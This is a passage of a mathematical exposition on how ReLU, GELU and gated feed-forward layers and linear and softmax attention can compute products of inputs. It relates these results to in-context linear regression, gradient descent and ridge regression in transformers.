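Each step uses a few ReLUs to fold the interval once more, which doubles the number of straight segments in the approximation. In a single layer, every new segment requires its own ReLU. After $m$ steps, the error is at most $1/4^{m+1}$ anywhere between 0 and 1. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that eleven layers with at most five units each are enough to square a number in this range with an error of at most one millionth. A single layer would need about 500 equal segments for the same accuracy.

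Yarotsky then multiplies numbers between $-M$ and $M$ by a variant of the squaring identity. If $f$ is the approximate square, the product is

$$2M^2\left( f\!\left(\frac{|u+v|}{2M}\right) - f\!\left(\frac{|u|}{2M}\right) - f\!\left(\frac{|v|}{2M}\right) \right).$$

(The paper has $M^2/8$ instead of $2M^2$, a slip that does not affect the theorem.) Dividing by $2M$ brings the inputs into the range where $f$ works. The result is exactly zero whenever $u$ or $v$ is zero. The depth and the number of weights grow in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the network's size as $O(\log(1/\epsilon) + \log M)$, so it grows only logarithmically with the range of the inputs. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) extends the idea to products of more than two numbers, again by scaling the inputs down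 and the result back up.

Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco calculate explicit numbers. For inputs between $-K$ and $K$ and an error $\epsilon$ below $K^2/2$, one ReLU product takes at most

$$30\log_2 K + 15\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon} + 25$$

weights. With $K = 30$ and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 270 weights in ten layers. A hundred times the accuracy costs about 100 more weights and four more layers.

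This efficiency requires depth. Yarotsky proved that a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers cannot approximate any smooth curved function with a size that grows only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$. With one hidden layer, the number of units must grow at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is about how fast the simple chain of segments grows. A transformer's feed-forward layer has only one hidden layer, so computing a product inside a single block takes comparatively many units with ReLU, but not with GELU.

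### Whole matrices

Hagiwara's premise is about matrices, and multiplying two $d \times d$ matrices in the usual way takes $d^3$ products of numbers. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks and Parametric PDEs*, Kutyniok, Petersen and colleagues (2019) use one of Yarotsky's product networks for each product and add up the outputs. The full network takes both matrices as input. For entries between $-1$ and 1, its size is $O(d^3 \log(1/\epsilon))$.

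Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco reduce the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 with Strassen's algorithm, a 1969 method that multiplies two $2 \times 2$ matrices with seven products instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks, it reduces the number of products for $64 \times 64$ matrices from $64^3 = 262{,}144$ to 117,649. But Strassen's method adds entries before multiplying them, so each small product network has to cover a wider range with greater accuracy. For $64 \times 64$ matrices with entries up to 1 and an error of 0.01, their bounds give about 58 million weights with Strassen's method and about 56 million with the ordinary one. Strassen's method starts to need fewer weights at around $128 \times 128$.

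If limited accuracy is acceptable, computing each product with four GELU units would take far fewer weights, 12 per product or about 3 million in all. That is still many weights for an operation that attention performs with none once it has computed its queries and keys.

Kutyniok and colleagues go on to invert matrices, which brings them close to Hagiwara's exercise with Gaussian elimination. They use a series that many people know for ordinary numbers,

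$$\frac{1}{1-a} = 1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + \dots,$$

which is valid when $a$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and has a counterpart for matrices. It needs only products and sums. Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco save work by factoring it: $(1+a)(1+a^2)(1+a^4)$ contains the first eight terms. For $a = 0.5$, the three factors give 1.992, and the exact answer is 2.

A ReLU network can solve a system of linear equations given as input by multiplying the approximate inverse by the right-hand side. Its size again grows roughly as $d^3$ times a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. So, in principle, a feed-forward network with access to all the examples can carry out the algebra of linear regression without attention, though the result covers only matrices for which the series converges at a guaranteed rate. Kutyniok and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist but do not examine whether training would find them.

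### Products that training finds

Two small experiments suggest that such weights may be hard to find through training. Jayakumar and colleagues trained networks on three simple functions of two lists of numbers: their sum, a gated combination and their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up). They counted how many weights a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a network with a multiplicative layer each needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1. As the lists grew longer, the number of weights needed for gating and dot products seemed to grow exponentially in the ReLU network but only quadratically in the multiplicative one. The ReLU network was the better choice for sums.

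ReLU networks can represent a dot product without exponential growth, because a dot product of two lists of length $d$ is a sum of $d$ products, and a modest chain of segments is enough for each. The growth in the experiment applies to the networks that training found, with 6,000 training steps and at most 200 hidden units. Longer training or a better method might have found the small solutions. Still, the experiment bears on Hagiwara's hypothesis more directly than the theorem does, because a network that could multiply in principle is of little use if training doesn't find the weights to do it.

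A built-in ability to multiply does not guarantee success either. *A Differentiable Transition Between Additive and Multiplicative Neurons* reports that a network with logarithms and exponentials did worse on a polynomial task than one that could move gradually from adding to multiplying during training, even though the first network had exactly the right structure for the task. The paper suggests that multiplicative networks with random initial weights get stuck in poor solutions, whereas the more flexible network can find sensible weights while it is still adding.

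### Gated feed-forward layers

Many newer transformers have a different kind of feed-forward layer, for which exact products are easy. A gated feed-forward layer computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them entry by entry. In its simplest form, the bilinear layer, this is

$$(xW_1) \odot (xW_2),$$

followed by another weight matrix. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, shows that every output is a weighted sum of products $x_j x_k$ of two entries of $x$. To get $uv$, let one unit's first weighted sum pick out $u$ and its second pick out $v$.

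The more common SwiGLU layer applies an elementwise function to one of the two factors before multiplying. The function is Swish,

$$\mathrm{Swish}(a) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

so that a unit with the weighted sums $a$ and $b$ outputs $\mathrm{Swish}(a)\,b$. This is not the product $ab$, but two units are enough to produce it. Swish has the property that

$$\mathrm{Swish}(a) - \mathrm{Swish}(-a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}} + \frac{a}{1+e^{a}} = a,$$

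because the two fractions $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $1/(1+e^{a})$ always add up to 1. Give the first unit the sums $a$ and $b$, give the second $-a$ and $b$, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(a)\,b - \mathrm{Swish}(-a)\,b = ab.$$

For $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the units output 5.285 and $-0.715$, and the difference is 6. For $a = 20$ and $b = 30$, the difference is 600. The method needs no scaling factor and works for inputs of any size, within the limits of computer arithmetic. It also works with ReLU or GELU in place of Swish.

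It does not work for every gate, because an exact product requires both factors to grow with the input. Some older gated layers use the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Such a unit outputs at most $|b|$ in size, so the growth argument applies again and a finite stack cannot multiply exactly on all inputs.

Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, connects gated layers with attention. If a unit's two weighted sums use the weight lists $q$ and $k$, their product can be written as $x q^\top k x^\top$, which has the form of an attention score. The two copies of $x$ are the same token in a gated layer but may be different tokens in attention. Breslow also observes that exchanging $a$ and $b$ changes the output because Swish is applied to only one of them. Subtracting the output of one unit from that of another removes this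 asymmetry. He presents the connection as an interpretation and does not test it.

Gated layers also perform well in practice. According to Sharkey, bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU or GELU layers for the same number of weights in language models of about 120 million weights, and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. As of 2023, he knew of no tests on larger models. At the tested size, then, a model could compute exact products within a token without performing worse than it would with ReLU or GELU, but the comparison does not show that multiplication caused the good results.

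A gated layer multiplies two computed numbers at each entry. This multiplication is neither an elementwise layer in Hagiwara's sense nor a weighted sum, so it doesn't contradict his premise as he words it. But it lets a transformer multiply inputs exactly outside attention, provided that both numbers are in the same token.

### What Premise 1 can still support

No finite stack of weighted sums and elementwise layers can multiply two continuously varying inputs exactly if its elementwise function is ReLU, GELU or tanh. With these conditions, Premise 1 is a theorem. Such networks can still multiply well enough to be useful on any bounded range, so the stronger reading of Premise 1 is false.

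Inside a transformer, the range of inputs is usually bounded. After layer normalisation rescales a row of $d$ numbers, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size, which is 16 for a row of 257 numbers. Trained scaling factors may change this limit, but they are the same for every prompt. A feed-forward layer with normalised inputs therefore never receives the enormous values for which its products must be wrong.

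The premise alone therefore cannot explain why one network learns from examples and another does not, but a difference in the number of units or weights they need might. Four GELU units can multiply two numbers that are already in the same token, but another part of the network has to bring them together first. A feed-forward network that takes in the whole prompt has both numbers from the start, but it needs extra units for every additional pair it has to multiply, and so for every additional example. Attention uses the same weights to multiply entries of different tokens, however long the prompt is.

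## Which products attention computes

Premise 2 of the argument is that attention can multiply two matrices from the input. This is easiest to check for linear self-attention, the version without the softmax. Hagiwara writes it as

$$\mathrm{LSA}(H) = (HW_3)(HW_1)^\top(HW_2).$$

Here $H$ is the layer's input, and $HW_3$, $HW_1$ and $HW_2$ are the queries, keys and values, so this is $QK^\top V$ in different notation. All three factors come from the prompt.

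### Selecting from a table of products

Without a softmax, one can multiply the three factors in either order. Starting with $QK^\top$ gives a score for every pair of rows. Hagiwara starts at the other end:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(H) = (HW_3)\,(W_1^\top H^\top H\, W_2).$$

The matrix $H^\top H$ is a table of products. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of columns $i$ and $j$ of $H$. The weight matrices on either side select from this table. If $W_1^\top$ contains only zeros and a few ones, it copies some rows of the table to new places and erases the rest, and $W_2$ does the same with columns. For example,

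$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} a & b & c \\ d & e & f \\ g & h & i \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & h \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The left matrix moves the third row to the top, and the right matrix moves the second column to the third position. If the matrices contain more ones, they can move a whole block. Hagiwara calls this "mask and move" and notes that it is essentially the copying operation of Akyürek and colleagues.

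The order of multiplication also affects the computation time. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, point out that linear self-attention takes time proportional to the length of the prompt, while ordinary attention takes time proportional to the square of that length. The square comes from the softmax, which requires computing the full table of scores between rows first.

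### Three factors, never two

Every term in the output of linear self-attention is a product of three numbers from the prompt and some weights, so multiplying the whole prompt by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^3$. Henry and colleagues call the layer "homogeneous cubical" in its input and note that a stack of $l$ such layers has degree $3^l$. Doubling every number in the prompt makes the output of one layer 8 times as large and the output of two layers 512 times as large.

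Each term in the output of linear self-attention is a product of three prompt entries, so doubling every entry of the prompt multiplies the output by eight. The same doubling multiplies the product $AB$ of two blocks of the prompt by only four. Linear self-attention therefore cannot return $AB$ by itself, even though $AB$ requires multiplying only two entries at a time.

Adding skip connections doesn't solve the problem. If every number in the prompt changes sign, the output of linear self-attention does too, because it multiplies three factors that each change sign. Anything a skip connection carries forward also changes sign, so the output of the whole stack must as well. But the correct product stays the same, since $(-u)(-v) = uv$. For $u = v = M$, the stack is therefore off by at least $M^2$ on either this input or its negative, which is no better than always answering zero. Elementwise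 layers followed by a weighted sum did equally badly.

Linear regression happens to suit this restriction. In the one-example prompt at the start, the prediction was $x \cdot u \cdot y$, a product of three inputs. Gaussian elimination suits it less well, because all seven products in the earlier worked example have two factors.

Hagiwara's remedy is to put a constant into the prompt. To multiply $A = 2$ by $B = 3$, he would use

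$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H^\top H = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 & 3 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The 1 in the last column serves only to get a plain 3 into the table, as $3 \cdot 1$. The two matrices from the mask-and-move example pick out the 3 in the bottom row and move it to the upper right corner. If $W_3$ keeps the first column of $H$ and erases the others, the layer returns

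$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The layer computes $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 1 = 6$. If we double $A$ and $B$ but not the 1, it returns 24, the correct product. If we double the 1 too, it returns 48, eight times the original output.

Without the third column, which holds the 1, the available terms are $A^3$, $A^2B$, $AB^2$ and $B^3$. For $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, these equal 8, 12, 18 and 27. A weight of 1/3 would turn the 18 into $AB = 6$ for this prompt, but it would give the wrong answer if $B$ changed. For larger matrices, the 1 becomes an identity matrix that every prompt must include.

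### Moving the constants into the layer

Hagiwara finds it unnatural to search for a prompt format that suits the network. Extended linear self-attention (ELSA) has the constants in the layer instead:

$$\mathrm{ELSA}(H) = (HW_3 + B_3)(HW_1 + B_1)^\top(HW_2 + B_2).$$

The $B$ matrices are weights, and setting them to zero gives back linear self-attention. To see what they add, replace each matrix with a single number. The product $(a+\alpha)(b+\beta)(c+\gamma)$ contains $abc$, but also $\alpha bc$, $\alpha\beta c$ and $\alpha\beta\gamma$, where the Greek letters are constants. The layer can thus produce terms with three, two, one or no inputs, and the weights can switch off the terms it doesn't need. In matrix form, this gives four kinds of output:

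| Output | One way to get it |
|---|---|
| Any constant matrix $C$ | Set all $W$ to zero, $B_3 = C$, and choose $B_1$ and $B_2$ so that $B_1^\top B_2$ is the identity |
| The input $H$ | Keep the same $B_1$ and $B_2$, set $B_3$ to zero and $W_3$ to the identity |
| A product of two blocks of $H$ | Make one factor constant |
| A product of three blocks of $H$ | Set all $B$ to zero |

(The first two recipes are for prompts with at least as many rows as columns. For wider prompts, Hagiwara uses the same idea with different factors.)

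The prompt for $2 \cdot 3$ no longer needs its third column. With suitable $W_3$ and $W_2$, and a $B_1$ with a single 1 in the lower right corner, ELSA computes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

from $H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$. The 1 in the middle is now a weight.

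Because ELSA can also return its input unchanged, it can act as a skip connection, and stacked layers can compute long chains of matrix products. Premise 2 is therefore true without qualification for linear self-attention plus constants. Ordinary transformers also have constants, such as the position information that many of them add to every token, so the restriction to three factors probably matters little in practice, while the softmax matters more.

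### What the softmax changes

In softmax attention, the scores $QK^\top$ are exact products of inputs, but the layer outputs only an average of the value rows, weighted by the softmax of the scores. If the values are 3 and 5, the output lies between 3 and 5, whatever the scores are.

The growth argument that ruled out exact products for ungated feed-forward networks also applies to softmax attention. The values are weighted sums of the input, so when all inputs grow by a factor of $s$, the values, and so any average of them, are at most $A + Bs$ in size for some constants $A$ and $B$. Summing several heads or adding a skip connection only changes the constants, and layer normalisation keeps its output within a fixed range. A transformer built from softmax attention and ungated feed-forward layers therefore cannot equal $uv$ on all inputs, because $uv$ grows with $s^2$. Gated feed-forward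 layers could remove this limit, but not if layer normalisation comes right before them, as it does in many models, because their inputs then stay bounded.

Restricting the inputs to a small range doesn't make exact products possible either, at least with GELU or tanh in the feed-forward layers. Softmax attention is analytic, like GELU and tanh, so the earlier argument applies here too.

For ReLU or GELU networks and softmax attention, no single standard of accuracy makes both premises true. If products must be exact, Premise 2 fails for softmax attention, the kind transformers use. If approximate products count, Premise 2 holds, but Premise 1 fails because feed-forward networks can multiply approximately too.

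### Approximate products from small scores

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) use a softmax to approximate products. They set a transformer's weights by hand so that it can run programs, and one of its instructions multiplies two matrices. The method works because $e^z$ is close to $1 + z$ when $z$ is small.

A version for two numbers goes like this. A token that holds $u$ attends to two others. One holds $v$ and gets the score $c\,uv$, where $c$ is a small weight. The other is a constant token with a large fixed score $C$. The proportion that goes to $v$'s token is

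$$\frac{e^{c\,uv}}{e^{c\,uv} + e^{C}} \approx \frac{e^{c\,uv}}{e^C} \approx \frac{1 + c\,uv}{e^C}.$$

If $v$'s token has the constant $e^C$ as its value and the constant token has value 0, the output is about $1 + c\,uv$. A weighted sum then subtracts 1 and divides by $c$. For $u = 2$, $v = 3$, $c = 0.01$ and $C = 10$, the result is 6.18, which is 3% above the true product, 6.

The constant token keeps the proportions for the tokens of interest from adding up to one. Without it, a high score for one of them would lower the proportions for the others, and the output would depend on all the scores.

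With 20 and 30 as inputs, the same head gives about 39,500 instead of 600, because $e^6$ is far larger than $1 + 6$. For even larger inputs, the result levels off at about 2.2 million, because the average cannot exceed the largest value, $e^{10}$. A smaller $c$ widens the usable range but magnifies errors, as a smaller $k$ did for the four GELU units.

Giannou and colleagues compute all entries of a matrix product at once in this way, with two layers and one head. Their prompt contains an identity matrix and a block of ones that never change, so they too rely on constants in the input. They feed the transformer's output back as its next input, so 13 layers can repeat an instruction as often as necessary. The transformer can therefore invert a matrix by Newton's method, which repeats multiplications and subtractions. They leave measuring the errors of these constructions to later work.

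They also argue that attention has an advantage over fully connected networks, because a ReLU network needs more layers to compute $x^2$ more accurately, whereas attention always needs two. This is true of ReLU networks that have to stay small, but a network of GELU units needs only one hidden layer, so the advantage is that of smooth functions over piecewise linear ones.

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. The prompt contains lists $w_i$ and $x_i$ and numbers $t_i$, and the network has to compute $w_i^\top x_i + t_i$, cut off at a lower and an upper limit. The construction uses a set of possible answers between the two limits, and attention selects the one closest to the true result. One attention layer with one head is enough, after a linear layer that prepares the prompt. Here, using more possible answers improves accuracy.

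Training also produces small scores, at least in one simple case. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single layer of softmax attention on regression prompts with 40 examples and five numbers per input. With two heads, the score for an example's input $x$ and the query $u$ was about $0.13\,x^\top u$ in one head and $-0.13\,x^\top u$ in the other. The first head multiplies its average of the $y$ values by about 3.5, the second multiplies its average by about $-3.5$, and the prediction is the sum of the two results.

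The opposite signs do the work that the subtraction of 1 did before. With small scores, each head returns roughly the plain average of the $y$ values plus a correction. The corrections have opposite signs in the two heads, so subtracting one head from the other cancels the plain average and doubles the correction. If the examples' inputs average to zero, what remains is about

$$2 \cdot 0.13 \cdot 3.5 = 0.91$$

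times the average of $(x^\top u)\,y$ over the examples. Each term is a product of three inputs, just as in linear self-attention. The result is close to a single step of gradient descent.

A small example uses the same weights but makes each input a single number. The examples are $x = 1$, $y = 3$ and $x = -1$, $y = -3$, and the query is $u = 2$. In the first head, the scores are 0.26 and $-0.26$, the proportions are 0.627 and 0.373, and the average is 0.763. The second head swaps the proportions and averages $-0.763$. The prediction is $3.5 \cdot 0.763 + 3.5 \cdot 0.763 = 5.34$. Linear self-attention with the same factor of 0.91 gives 5.46, and the correct answer is 6. For $u = 20$, linear self-attention gives 54.6, but the two softmax heads give 20.8. Their prediction can never exceed 21, which is 7 times the largest $y$, so the approximation is good only for queries of roughly the size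 seen in training.

Training with four heads led to nearly the same predictor as training with two. A model with one head has no second head to cancel the plain average. Its scores were about four times as large, and its predictions were worse. He and colleagues also prove that the weights develop this pattern under a simplified model of training. So on this task, one layer of trained softmax attention computes approximate products of inputs. A model with many layers and feed-forward networks between them may do something else.

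### Attention heads that act as neurons

Attention can imitate feed-forward layers, which can themselves imitate multiplication. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that a single attention head can exactly replace one unit of a feed-forward layer if the unit uses Swish, the function $x/(1+e^{-x})$.

They add one constant token to the prompt and let every other token attend only to itself and to the constant token. Let $x$ be the weighted sum that the unit would compute for some token. The head gives the token a score of 0 for itself and $-x$ for the constant token. The softmax turns these scores into

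$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-x}}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The token's own value is $x$ and the constant token's value is zero, so the average is $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is Swish. For $x = 2$, the proportions are 0.881 and 0.119, and the head returns $0.881 \cdot 2 = 1.762$.

The usual approximation of GELU by a rescaled Swish is off by at most about 0.02, and a steep enough Swish approximates ReLU arbitrarily closely. Attention heads can therefore replace every feed-forward layer of a transformer, exactly or approximately. Huben and Morris wanted this for interpretability research, which had made more progress on attention than on feed-forward layers. The conversion requires one head per hidden unit, so each layer of GPT-3, which has 96 heads, would need 49,152 more. The new heads are much smaller than the old ones, but Huben and Morris still expect the conversion to slow a model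 down.

Language models are not built this way, but the construction is relevant to Hagiwara's argument. The head multiplies $x$ by a proportion that also depends on $x$, so both factors come from the prompt. The result is still an elementwise function, which Hagiwara classes among the components that cannot multiply. The two kinds of component are therefore less distinct than the premises suggest. When every token can attend only to itself and a constant, attention is a feed-forward layer, so anything more it can do must come from attending to other tokens.

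### One set of weights for any number of tokens

This suggests a better version of Premise 2: attention can combine any number of tokens in proportions that depend on the prompt, and it uses the same weights for all of them.

In regression prompts with 20 numbers per input, each row has 21 entries, so the combined matrix $W_QW_K^\top$ has $21 \cdot 21 = 441$ entries. The same matrix produces $41^2 = 1{,}681$ scores for 40 examples and a query, and 10,201 scores for 100 examples and a query. A feed-forward network that takes the whole prompt as one long row needs 800 separate products to compare the query with 40 examples. At four GELU units per product, this requires 9,600 weights, or 24,000 for 100 examples. Training also has to find the weights for the hundredth example separately from those for the first, even though both sets perform the same computation.

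Fixed mixing can bring numbers from any token to any other, but unlike attention, it uses the same proportions for every prompt. In the worked example with $u = 2$, the first head gave 63% of its attention to the example with $x = 1$. With $u = -2$, the head would give that example 37%, without any change in the model's weights.

The softmax helps attention give sensible results when the same weights are used for prompts of different lengths. He and colleagues trained their models on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on other lengths, and the error of all the softmax models fell as the number of examples grew. Linear self-attention adds up contributions from all examples without dividing by their number, so if its weights were trained for 40 examples, a prompt with 80 roughly doubles the prediction. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*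 (2026) avoids this by dividing the layer's output by the number of examples, which the softmax does automatically.

Hagiwara's own constructions lack this advantage. When he uses linear self-attention for ridge regression, he places the examples in the columns of $H$, and the weight matrices act on columns. With $n$ examples and $d$ numbers per input, each weight matrix is square, with $2n + d + 3$ rows. For 40 examples with 20 numbers each, that is $103 \times 103$, and adding one example requires new $105 \times 105$ matrices. Placing the examples in rows, as other researchers do, would solve the problem for linear self-attention but not for ELSA, because the $B$ matrices have the same shape as the prompt. Hagiwara's extension makes attention better at matrix algebra, but unless all the rows of each $B$ are equal, it works only for prompts of one length and so loses the property that most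 clearly separates attention from a feed-forward network.

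## Why learning from examples calls for products

Attention can multiply entries of different tokens, but this matters for in-context learning only if learning from examples involves such products. Learning linear regression from examples does involve them, and a single step of gradient descent shows where they come from.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks, but it can also fit a linear rule to a handful of examples. Start with a guess for the hidden list $w$, measure how far its predictions are from the examples, and change $w$ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For $n$ examples, the error is

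$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_1 - w^\top x_1)^2 + \dots + (y_n - w^\top x_n)^2\right],$$

and its gradient, the direction in which it grows fastest, is

$$-(y_1 - w^\top x_1)\,x_1 - \dots - (y_n - w^\top x_n)\,x_n.$$

If the first guess is $w = 0$, the gradient is $-\sum y_i x_i$. A step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction gives $w = \eta \sum y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a query $u$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top u).$$

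When the formula is expanded, each term multiplies an example's $y$, an entry of its $x$ and the matching entry of the query. These three numbers all come from the prompt, so only $\eta$ can be a weight of the network.

Take the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which both follow the rule "double the input", with the query 3 and $\eta = 0.2$. The prediction is

$$0.2 \cdot (2 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 0.2 \cdot 30 = 6,$$

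which is correct.

The step size was chosen to suit these examples, though. When each input is a single number, one step gives exactly the right rule if $\eta$ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which here is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, which follow the same rule, $\eta = 0.2$ gives a prediction of 12 instead of 6. If training fixes $\eta$, a single step can have the right size only on average.

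### Every regression learner has to multiply

A network that performed linear regression perfectly would have to multiply numbers in its prompt, whether it used gradient descent or another algorithm, because the correct answers contain such products. Suppose the prompt has a single example with $x = 1$ and some $y$. The rule is then "multiply by $y$", and the correct answer to the query $u$ is $yu$. With 20 numbers per input, take 20 examples, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The correct answer is now $y_1u_1 + \dots + y_{20}u_{20}$, the dot product of the examples' outputs and the query.

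The limits on multiplication therefore apply to regression too. No finite stack of weighted sums with ReLU, GELU or tanh can learn linear rules exactly from all possible prompts, and neither can a transformer that adds softmax attention to such layers. Both can do so approximately on a bounded range.

A network that only adds a contribution from the examples to a contribution from the query does just as badly on average over random prompts, which hardly ever have such tidy inputs. Its prediction has the form $f(\text{examples}) + g(u)$. In the regression task of Garg and colleagues, the entries of $w$ and $u$ are positive or negative with equal probability, independently of each other. The correct answer $w^\top u$ therefore averages to zero over the possible rules for any given query, and over the possible queries for any given set of examples. Neither $f$ nor $g$ can predict any part of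 it, so the best network of this form always answers zero.

The need for products depends on the rule changing from prompt to prompt. If $w$ were the same every time, training could store it in the network's weights, and a weighted sum of the query's entries would be enough.

### The step as an attention layer

Linear self-attention computes sums of three-factor products, which is just what the gradient step requires. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which a single layer carries out the step. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, use a slightly simpler version. For the example above, it is

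$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_Q = W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The queries and keys keep only the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The values keep only the outputs, multiplied by $\eta$, which makes them 0.4, 0.8 and 0. The last row's scores are $3 \cdot 1 = 3$, $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ and $3 \cdot 3 = 9$, and the layer's output for that row is

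$$3 \cdot 0.4 + 6 \cdot 0.8 + 9 \cdot 0 = 6.$$

The query's score with itself is the highest of the three, but it has no effect because the missing answer is written as zero.

A second step needs a little more care, since it starts from the new $w$ and the prompt has no place to store it. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid storing $w$ at all. Their layer subtracts from each example's $y$ whatever the rule found so far already explains, and the next layer fits a rule to the remainder. With $\eta = 0.1$ and attention only to the two examples, this gives:

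| | $y$ of example 1 | $y$ of example 2 | Last entry of the query's row | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The layer also subtracts from the query's row, so the last entry of that row is the prediction with its sign reversed. Each layer halves the remaining error. When the prediction is written in terms of the original prompt, the first layer produces terms with three factors, the second adds terms with five, and the third adds terms with seven.

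### How good is a single step?

Mahankali and colleagues prove that, in a network with one layer of single-head linear self-attention, the weights with the lowest expected squared error carry out exactly one step of gradient descent from $w = 0$. The proof assumes that the entries of $w$ and of all the inputs are independent standard normal random numbers, and that each $y$ includes some normal noise.

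They also give a formula for the best $\eta$. For $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it works out to

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}.$$

On the scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the resulting error is

$$\frac{d + 1 + \sigma^2}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}.$$

For 40 examples with 20 numbers each and negligible noise, this error is $21/61$, or about 0.34. The small transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 on such prompts. It reached 0.02 with 20 examples, while a single step would need about 1,030 examples to do the same. So the optimal one-layer solution still learns regression poorly, although it computes products exactly.

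The result depends on how the inputs are distributed. If some directions vary more than others, the best layer still takes one step but first rescales the directions (preconditioning). How the outputs are generated matters less. Even if the $y$ values come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights, the best layer performs the same step of *linear* regression with a different $\eta$.

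One layer cannot divide. Its prediction contains products of at most two of the examples' inputs, but the best possible predictor has to divide by a quantity computed from those inputs.

### Ridge regression and Hagiwara's two constructions

That predictor is ridge regression. If the rows of $X$ are the examples' inputs and $y$ is the list of their outputs, the ridge solution is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

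where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty on large coefficients. For single-number inputs, it is simply

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

For the two examples above, ridge regression estimates the weight as $10/(5+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$, this is 2, the least-squares answer. With $\lambda = 1$, it is about 1.67, and the prediction for the query 3 falls from 6 to 5. The penalty helps only when the data are noisy. If the entries of $w$ have variance 1, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ is the best possible predictor.

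Both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ are products of inputs, and the inverse is a division. Gradient descent replaces the division with repeated multiplication and addition. Hagiwara writes the update as

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(X^\top y - X^\top X w - \lambda w).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, $w$ starts at 0 and moves to 1, then 1.4, then 1.56 on the same two examples, approaching 1.67.

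His first construction performs one such update with a layer of ordinary linear self-attention and a skip connection. It keeps $w$ in the prompt, in a column of its own. The layer has three heads, one for each term, and each head has to multiply exactly three factors:

| Head | Adds to $w$ | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\eta X^\top y$ | $\sqrt{\eta}\,X^\top$ | $\sqrt{\eta}\,y$ | 1 |
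| 2 | $-\eta X^\top X w$ | $-\sqrt{\eta}\,X^\top$ | $\sqrt{\eta}\,X$ | $w$ |
| 3 | $-\eta\lambda w$ | $-\sqrt{\eta\lambda}\,I$ | $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}\,I$ | $w$ |

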